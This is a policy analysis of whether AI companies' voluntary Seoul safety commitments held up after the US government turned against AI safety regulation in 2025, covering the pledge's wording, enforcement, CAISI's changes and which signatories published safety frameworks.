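# Whether AI companies' international safety pledges outlast a change of course by their home government

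## What the companies promised before 2025 and what could hold them to it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments for short, are a voluntary pledge by companies that build the most capable AI systems. The British and South Korean governments announced it on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies had signed by then, and four more joined in February 2025. The signatories promised to test their models for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, to state in advance what level of danger would be too high, and to hold back any model they could not keep below that level. Eleven of the twenty have their headquarters in the United States, whose government backed the summit in 2024 and turned away from this kind of policy in 2025.

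No court can enforce the pledge, so whether it survives the loss of the home government's support depends on why companies keep it. They might keep it simply because they made it in public, or only where something else supports it, such as a sympathetic home government, another country's law, or rivals who accept the same limits. Much also depends on exactly what they promised, and the wording leaves them more leeway than the announcement suggested.

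### The 2023 White House commitments

The Seoul commitments had an American predecessor. In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to accept a list of eight voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, trace two later rounds: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The list, which first appeared in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers these subjects:

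1. internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model
2. sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments
3. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against hackers and insiders
4. rewards for outsiders who report flaws
5. watermarks or other means of recognising AI-generated sound and images
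6. public reports on what each major new model can do, where it falls short and how it fared in safety tests
7. research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. AI for large problems such as climate change and early cancer detection

None of the eight promises obliges a company to hold back a model that tests badly. The July promises about particular models were also narrow, applying only to models more powerful than the industry's best, including GPT-4. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model, so a firm some way behind the leaders would also have to report on its next big release.

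Both versions contain the same sentence on duration, which states that the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Read literally, only such regulations would end the commitments, so a change of president would not. Wang and colleagues point out that when a later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, the companies' commitments did not end with it. But "intend" is weak wording, and the sentence rests on the assumption that regulation was coming. The July document described the commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the fact sheet for the second round, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presented them as a bridge to government action. Neither document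 provides for a government that decides against regulating. In that case the intention has no end date, and nobody is responsible for monitoring it.

### What a safety framework is

Before the Seoul summit, three companies had already gone further than the White House list by publishing safety frameworks, documents in which a company says which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it finds intolerable, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, names these three frameworks as the inspiration for the Seoul commitments, which in effect asked the rest of the industry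 to do what the three companies said they were already doing.

A framework works by setting thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a later edition of the comparison, gives many examples. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two levels. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development.

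A threshold becomes a pause commitment when the company adds that it will not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below that threshold. Halting deployment means giving up sales of a finished product, whereas halting development means stopping a training run, perhaps while a competitor's continues. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development.

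### The Seoul text, paragraph by paragraph

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's archived copy of the full text, begins with each signatory's pledge to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. No other commitment in the text has a deadline.

The preamble also repeats all eight White House subjects as "current best practices", nearly word for word but without the sentence about regulation. Google, OpenAI and the other companies on both lists therefore made those promises twice, the second time with no end date. Eight numbered paragraphs follow the preamble.

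In Paragraph I, companies promise to assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, always before deployment and "as appropriate" before and during training. The assessments should cover what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and should consider the results of outside evaluators where appropriate.

Under paragraph II, the company sets thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless it mitigates them. It explains how it chose those thresholds, gives specific examples, and monitors how close a model has come to them. A note at the end of the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A framework that only rules out "unacceptable risk" would not meet this standard, because nobody could tell when the company had gone too far.

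Under Paragraph III, the company is to explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing how the model behaves or securing its weights.

Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise in the document. It requires each company to set out a process for models that reach a risk threshold, under which the company continues development and deployment only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. In the extreme, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation suffices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that ensures prevention takes precedence over commercial pressure. The promise is strong in form, since it covers training as well as release and makes no exception for when a rival presses ahead. But it does not ensure that prevention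 comes first, because the company sets the thresholds, chooses the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. A company that would rather never stop can set its thresholds high without breaking paragraph IV.

In Paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in all of this and to follow emerging standards. Paragraph VI, the only paragraph in the part on accountability, covers who within the company is responsible and what resources they have. It provides for no outside auditor and no consequence for failure.

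The last two paragraphs are about transparency. Paragraph VII commits companies to report publicly on how they carry out the first six, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Paragraph VIII commits them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework, so a company can comply by explaining that outsiders take no part.

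All eight paragraphs apply only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. A signatory whose models trail the leaders can argue that the paragraphs require very little of it for now.

### The home government's part

The Seoul text defines a company's home government as that of the country where the company is headquartered. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) named the first sixteen signatories. On 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined them.

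| Home country | Signatories of the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|
| United States (11) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| China (3) | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| South Korea (2) | Naver, Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates (2) | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada (1) | Cohere |
| France (1) | Mistral AI |

The text refers to home governments at several points. Under paragraph I, a company's risk assessment may draw on its home government's own tests of a model. Under paragraph II, companies should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments, and align them with relevant international agreements to which those governments are party. Under paragraph VII, the home government or a body it appoints is among those who should receive the details a company withholds from the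 public.

In May 2024 this suited the American companies well enough. Their government had just joined the Seoul Declaration, a statement of common purpose by ten countries and the European Union, reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A day later it signed a ministerial statement in which, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals due for discussion before the French summit. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out together where risks become severe. China's government signed neither statement, so the clause on international agreements had less to apply to for the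 Chinese signatories from the start.

On paper, a company's pledge hardly changes if its home government withdraws, because the government's participation is not a condition of the promise and the phrase "as appropriate" follows most mentions of it. An American company whose government has lost interest in thresholds is still committed to setting them and to the halt in paragraph IV. In practice, the withdrawal matters more. Countries may never do the half of the work that Donelan assigned to them, which would leave each company to choose its own threshold. There may also be no one in the home government interested in reading confidential test results. A government could also stay involved with different aims. If officials who care mostly about speed advise a company to raise its thresholds, that advice counts as the home government "input" that paragraph II provides for.

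### The right to revise

Near the top of the text, the signatories state that their approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, and they promise to explain any changes in public updates.

Some such clause was surely necessary, because nobody in 2024 knew how to measure most of these risks, and a company that could not correct a bad test would be stuck with it. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, welcomed this emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. But the clause allows a company to make its framework less strict without anyone else's approval and without announcing the change before it takes effect. The reason does not have to be scientific, even though the sentence begins with the state of the science. A company could satisfy the wording by publishing "Our competitors are not doing this" as its reason.

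It is less clear whether the clause also covers the promise not to develop or deploy. The clause applies to the approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and the promise is in paragraph IV, so a company could claim the right to revise it like the rest. But the approaches are ways of meeting three fixed outcomes, the first being that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks. A commitment never to build a model that the company cannot make safe also looks more like a limit on those approaches than one of them. The second reading, under which the promise cannot be revised, seems better, because the pledge would mean little if a company could drop its central promise by publishing a blog post. However, the text does not rule out the first reading, and it gives no one the authority to decide between them.

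### What could make the promise bind

Reputation is the most obvious thing that could hold the companies to their promises, because they made them in public and could be seen to break them. At the launch, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. Reputation works for some of the promises. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a running list of signatories with and without one. It works much less well for a promise to stop a training run, because outsiders learn of a breach only if the company or a leaker tells them. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. They scored sixteen companies on the White House list and found public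 evidence for only about half of it on average.

How much a company loses by keeping its promise depends on what its rivals do. A company that pauses alone loses customers to those that continue, but the loss is much smaller if everyone pauses. Some safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. The Seoul text has no such clause, but the companies that signed it face the same pressure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments lowest in its sample for institutional design, on the grounds that companies revise them unilaterally and that when one lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

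*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely. In this model, punishing all risk-taking can do harm. Letting developers choose, and then punishing only those who signed the agreement and broke it, gives socially beneficial results in every short-race scenario the model covers. Peers or an institution can impose the punishment, but one of them has to. Companies joined the Seoul commitments voluntarily, but the commitments included no punishment for breaking them.

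*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer that shares revenue with a specialist firm adapting its technology. Each decides how much to invest in safety. If a regulator sets minimum levels slightly above what the firms would have chosen themselves, with the specialist's raised by twice as much as the developer's, both firms end up better off however they split the revenue, and the product is safer. They could not reach this outcome without the regulator because neither could guarantee its own investment to the other. Rational companies may therefore want a law that binds them, provided that it binds the others too. But a minimum that is too low can lead the general-purpose developer to cut its own investment, leaving the product barely compliant and less safe than with no rule at all. Because the two firms are supplier and customer rather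 than competitors, the result applies to a race between laboratories only by analogy, but the difficulty of making a promise credible is the same.

Consumer protection law can also apply to voluntary promises. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a law firm's comment on the White House list, argues that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce such pledges as statements to consumers. The FTC Act lets the agency act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, wherever the company made it. The agency has used that power against firms that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes for transferring Europeans' data, and the states have nearly identical laws. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprinted the White House commitments on its website, which makes the argument easier to apply to OpenAI.

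A claim that a company deceived consumers by breaking its pledge has weak spots. Pledges that use words like "prioritize" are hard to break, as Kelley Drye concedes, and a lawyer would have to show that a pledge made to governments at a summit misled consumers. A company can also avoid a claim over its future conduct by announcing that it has dropped the promise, since it is then not deceiving anyone about what it will do.

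The FTC opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes it as an investigation of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The FTC's subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, and eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. As far as has been reported, none of these actions is based on the Seoul commitments. The state attorneys general are more independent of Washington than the FTC, which is part of the home government and whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task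 force.

The home government is the last body that could hold companies to their pledges. It can test models, read what companies will not publish, and legislate. The prospect of legislation may have mattered most in 2024, when many who welcomed the Seoul commitments saw them as a step toward law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, saw them as a foundation for domestic regulation. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* compares the process with aviation, where company practice grew into industry standards and then into binding rules. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued that company frameworks do not guard sufficiently against competitive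 pressure and that binding legal requirements are necessary. A company that expects a law has good reason to keep its pledge in the meantime, since it will have to comply soon anyway and its record may shape the rules. It loses that reason if it stops expecting a law.

### Four tests of durability

A pledge can survive in one respect but not in another, so four tests are needed to distinguish the possibilities.

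- Standing: the company has not renounced the pledge.
- Publication: the document it promised exists.
- Content: later versions have not weakened what the document requires.
- Conduct: the company follows it when doing so is costly.

A company can easily say that its pledges still stand. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (7 February 2025), OpenAI wrote that it remained committed to what it had promised at earlier summits. Such a statement passes the first test but is little evidence about the fourth.

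An invented company, Tarn Labs, shows how much the tests can differ. Tarn signs in Seoul and publishes its framework on time, in January 2025. In it, Tarn says it will not release a model that makes novices more than twice as likely to complete certain dangerous laboratory procedures as they would be with a search engine, unless its safeguards bring the increase back within that limit. A year later, Tarn has a model that triples the success rate, and none of its safeguards help. It publishes a new version of the framework with a fivefold threshold, explaining that the old one was too cautious given what competitors allow, and releases the model. Some months later, with a rival about to launch, Tarn releases another model, which raises the rate sixfold even with safeguards on.

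Throughout, Tarn states on its website that it stands by the Seoul commitments. It passes on standing and publication. It failed on content when it moved the threshold from two to five, although it gave its reasons in public, as the revision clause provides. It also failed on conduct with the last release. The first release broke no rule then in force, so anyone who checked only whether Tarn followed its current framework would have found nothing wrong.

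The test for content often requires judgement, because a revision may tighten one provision and loosen another, leaving it unclear whether the pledge as a whole has become weaker. The test for conduct works only when keeping a promise requires a company to give something up. A company whose models have never come near a threshold has had no occasion to break its promise, so it has not kept it in any meaningful sense.

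A pass also doesn't show that the company acted because of the pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit and might well have kept them without it, so their documents are weak evidence that the summit changed anything. A framework from a company that had none in May 2024 is better evidence.

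## What the United States government withdrew in 2025 and what it kept

At the end of 2024, the US government required reports on the most powerful models, ran an institute that tested models and wrote safety guidance, backed the Seoul commitments abroad, and gave the American companies that had signed them some reason to expect regulation. Between January and July 2025, the Trump administration ended the reporting requirement, stopped backing the commitments abroad, and came out against new regulation. It kept the institute but renamed it and narrowed its job. By 2026, more companies had agreed to government testing than under Biden.

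### The January orders

The reporting requirement came from Biden's executive order on AI, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to the law firm Covington's summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), developers of certain "dual-use foundation models" had to red-team them and report information to the federal government. These duties applied only to general-purpose models that posed a serious risk to security and met certain technical requirements, so Covington expected most AI systems to be exempt. Biden based the duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

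The order covered few models, and they were largely the same ones that the Seoul commitments cover. A developer that failed to test one as promised could therefore also have been breaking a legal duty. None of the government's other support for the pledges had the force of law.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. It is item 59 of the 78 that he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In the opening paragraph, he criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI. Three days later he issued a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to keep and extend American "dominance" in AI, for the sake of the country's security, its economy and people's well-being. He told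 his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. He told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy. The new order placed no duties on AI companies to replace those in Biden's order.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) gives the administration's reasons. It calls Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and says they would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. It also calls for AI free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

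"Burdensome" is hard to defend as a description of what Biden had required. The duties fell on a handful of developers, and the leading ones had already promised in public to test their models and report the results. The complaint makes more sense as a worry about what would come next, and the White House later put it that way in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which objects that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". A government that believes it is in a race with China, and that rules tend to grow, has a coherent reason to remove the first ones early. But the revocation also made a federal law look less likely, which weakened one of the companies' reasons for keeping their pledges.

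### The Paris summit

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He argued that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. He also suggested that safety regulations requested by large incumbents may be meant to protect those companies rather than the public. The United States declined to sign the summit's closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which about sixty governments and international bodies supported, including China's government.

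The United States' refusal to sign the statement had a limited effect on the Seoul pledge. Britain, which had announced the pledge together with South Korea, did not sign either. Its government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The statement mentioned the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits only in passing, and it contained none of the shared risk thresholds that ministers had agreed in Seoul to develop.

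Vance's speech probably mattered more, because after it no American company could expect its own government to press for such thresholds. The speech came one day after the deadline for publishing safety frameworks, so it cannot be the reason any company missed it. The January orders could have influenced that decision, since companies had known about them for three weeks.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

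On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

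The remit that followed is milder than the complaint. Lutnick gave CAISI these tasks, among others:

- making voluntary agreements with AI developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
- developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helping industry write voluntary standards
- assessing foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors in those of adversaries
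- representing American interests abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments

MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Almost a year later, Tom's Hardware took a similar view in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, writing that the rhetoric had shifted but the centre was still evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

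That is right about the testing but less so about the guidance. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A decent argument for this is that a small office does better with dangers it can measure. But the list leaves out the danger that a model might escape its developer's control. That danger is harder to demonstrate in advance, and it is the one on which a company setting its own threshold most needs outside advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift across federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

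CAISI's task abroad is a clearer break from earlier policy. CAISI was the American body best qualified to help negotiate the international agreements that the Seoul text depends on, but it now had instructions to resist foreign regulation it considered unnecessary.

### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises it for businesses as a focus on deregulation, permits, procurement and export controls to secure American domination of AI. The first part of the plan calls for a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". After this, a company could hardly keep treating its pledge as preparation for a federal law. In December Trump extended the policy to the states with an order against their AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House,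 2025).

The same plan gave CAISI more to do. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI was to lead assessments of models for national-security risks and be part of what the plan calls an "AI evaluations ecosystem". Regulators were to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. The administration was therefore willing to assess what frontier models could do, as long as the companies took part voluntarily and the results did not lead to new rules.

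### Government testing up to the summer of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that they did not provide for publishing the results. They also did not cover the other frontier developers.

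Both agreements survived the change of government, although CAISI renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. On 5 May 2026, NIST, which houses CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could test the models' underlying capabilities.

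American companies had more support from their home government for testing in May 2026 than in May 2024, but it is less clear how useful the tests were. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found CAISI "sidelined" in the summer of 2026, with strong technical staff whom nobody was legally required to listen to. The White House had removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Transformer also found that the reports OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute, which has almost six times CAISI's funding, and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the public can no longer tell.

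By June 2026 the administration had become more worried about frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, traces this to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The White House drafted an order for voluntary government review of new models and invited the heads of the leading companies to see Trump sign it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that a few last-minute calls stopped the order, although it disclaimed any mandatory authority. Trump said the next morning that the order got in the way of America's lead over China, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

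On 2 June he signed another order on the same subject, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role. The government finalised the resulting framework in August but had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

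The US government was thus setting its own threshold, but it covers only cyber risks. When a model crosses it, the government gets an early look, but nothing has to be halted. Outsiders cannot judge whether a model has crossed it.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or Fable, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Both models went offline. The department lifted the controls about three weeks later, DW reported. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little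 sign that the test results influenced the decision.

The Center for American Progress calls this licensing without a law, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The practice also makes the companies' conduct harder to interpret. OpenAI's limited release is not evidence that its pledge held, even though it resembles the restraint that the Seoul commitments ask for, because Altman called the government's request "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch.

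CAISI's independence became more doubtful in the autumn. By November it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). It also had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

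### Did Washington ask companies to drop the pledge?

The two orders of January 2025, the fact sheet, Lutnick's statement and the order of June 2026 do not mention the Seoul commitments. Officials could have privately asked companies to abandon them, and these documents would not show it. But the administration said it objected to compulsory rules, foreign regulation and ideological bias, so a voluntary promise that no one could enforce was not an obvious target. The most plausible reading is that the US government stopped caring about the pledge.

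Officials did attack one signatory over safety. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Jones Walker. Vance had raised much the same suspicion in Paris, and Sacks aimed it at Anthropic's campaigning for safety policy rather than at its own safety framework. The Pentagon went further in March 2026 and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its guardrails on autonomous weapons. In that case officials punished a company for keeping a restriction, but the restriction concerned what the military could use the model for, whereas the Seoul commitments concern whether a model is too dangerous to build or release.

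After January 2025, most American signatories had to do without their government's help in keeping the pledge, but they did not have to defy the government to keep it. So the fact that most pledges still stood at the end of 2025 is weak evidence that they could withstand real opposition. Anthropic's record is more informative because it had more reason to fear its government than the others did.

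## Who published a safety framework by the February 2025 deadline

The deadline for the Seoul signatories to publish safety frameworks, 10 February 2025, fell three weeks after Trump took office. It was therefore the first test of whether American companies would keep their promises once their government lost interest. Compliance is easy to check, but the test is undemanding, because a company gives up very little by writing a framework compared with holding back a model.

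Ten of the twenty signatories met the deadline. xAI had only a draft in February, and Nvidia seems to have published its framework in March. As of December 2025, the other eight had still not published a framework for severe risks.

### The twenty signatories

| Signatory | Home country | First framework | By 10 February 2025? | Most recent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | September 2023 | Yes | In place, July 2026 |
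| OpenAI | United States | December 2023 | Yes | In place, July 2026 |
| Google | United States | May 2024 | Yes | In place, July 2026 |
| Magic | United States | 2024 | Yes | In place, December 2025 |
| Meta | United States | 3 February 2025 | Yes | In place, July 2026 |
| Microsoft | United States | 8 February 2025 | Yes | In place, March 2026 |
| Amazon | United States | About 9 February 2025 | Yes | In place, December 2025 |
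| xAI | United States | February 2025 (draft) | Late: draft only | In place, July 2026 |
| Nvidia | United States | Probably March 2025 | Late | In place, December 2025 |
| IBM | United States | Never (summary of existing practices) | No | None, December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | United States | Never | No | None, December 2025 |
| Naver | South Korea | 2024 | Yes | In place, December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Never (on-device AI only) | No | None, December 2025 |
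| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Early February 2025 | Yes | In place, December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Never | No | None, December 2025 |
| Cohere | Canada | Early February 2025 | Yes | In place, December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | France | Never | No | None, December 2025 |
| Zhipu AI | China | Never | No | None, December 2025 |
| MiniMax | China | Never | No | None, December 2025 |
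| 01.AI | China | Never | No | None, December 2025 |

This record relies mainly on METR's running list. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, a copy of the list from March 2026, gives the framework dates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates Naver's framework to 2024.

Some of the other dates are less certain. METR appears to list the frameworks in order of publication, which would put Magic's in 2024 and those of G42 and Cohere between Meta's and Microsoft's. Amazon's file name contains the numbers 2-7 and 2-9, presumably dates. The xAI draft that METR links to is dated 20 February in its file name, though xAI may have posted an earlier copy by the deadline. The draft only outlined thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk, without committing xAI to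 use them. In mid-March, METR still listed Nvidia as having no framework, but it included the company in a comparison later that month.

A framework first published in 2026 is weak evidence about the Seoul pledge compared with one from the months around February 2025, because by 2026 large developers had legal reasons to have a framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, which succeeded a version from May 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

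### What the deadline did

Five of the ten companies that met the deadline, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon, published their frameworks in the week before the summit, more than eight months after Seoul. The deadline very likely explains why all five finished in the same week. Three of them are American, and they published even though Trump had already revoked Biden's order.

This is the best evidence that the Seoul pledge changed what companies did, but it doesn't show that the pledge could withstand much pressure. A framework published on 3 or 8 February was probably nearly finished by 20 January, and abandoning it then would have saved the company almost nothing. As far as the public record shows, nobody in Washington had asked for a framework to be abandoned.

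Two of the four companies that joined the pledge that week, Nvidia and Magic, are American. They may have agreed to join before the inauguration, but they allowed their names to be added to the list after it. Nvidia then had three days to publish a framework, so its lateness doesn't count much against it.

The eight companies that missed the deadline had still not published a framework by December 2025, when METR counted the same twelve companies as in late March. Nobody with any authority seems to have pressed the eight to catch up. As of June 2026, the UK government had not updated its page on the commitments since 7 February 2025, when it added the last four names. The page still listed all twenty companies without indicating which had kept their promise.

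### IBM's and Samsung's documents

In its March 2025 comparison, METR counts twelve companies that published safety frameworks. It excludes IBM and Samsung, but notes in a footnote that they published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. IBM summarised its existing practices for governing AI, and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other product rather than in a data centre.

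That seems right, because the promise was to publish a framework "focused on severe risks", and a summary of ordinary corporate governance is not one. Samsung's case is a bit more sympathetic, since the Seoul text covers only frontier models and a company that mostly makes AI small enough to run on a phone could say that it had nothing to report. However, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic were not leading the field either, and they all published frameworks. METR also offers an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI, which a smaller developer could have used as a starting point.

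### The Midas Project's grades

METR records whether a framework exists and warns that inclusion is not an endorsement. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, applied a stricter test by checking whether companies had publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Its report, released on 19 February 2025, gave a letter grade to each of the sixteen companies that had signed in May 2024 but left out the four that joined just before the deadline. The grades reflect the quality of the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out.

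The Midas Project graded sixteen companies on how well they had kept the pledge. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

These results are broadly consistent with METR's list, despite the different counts. METR listed frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories, if xAI's draft counts, while the Midas Project found that only six had fulfilled the whole pledge. So at least four companies, including Meta and xAI, had published a document that fell short. The six F grades probably went to the six original signatories without a framework on METR's list (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and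 Zhipu), although the announcement does not name the recipients.

The letter grades are an advocacy group's judgement, and another reviewer might have graded Meta or Microsoft differently. But Meta's framework illustrates the underlying complaint. It promises to secure the company's most dangerous models only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta decides what is commercially practicable, so the promise constrains it little.

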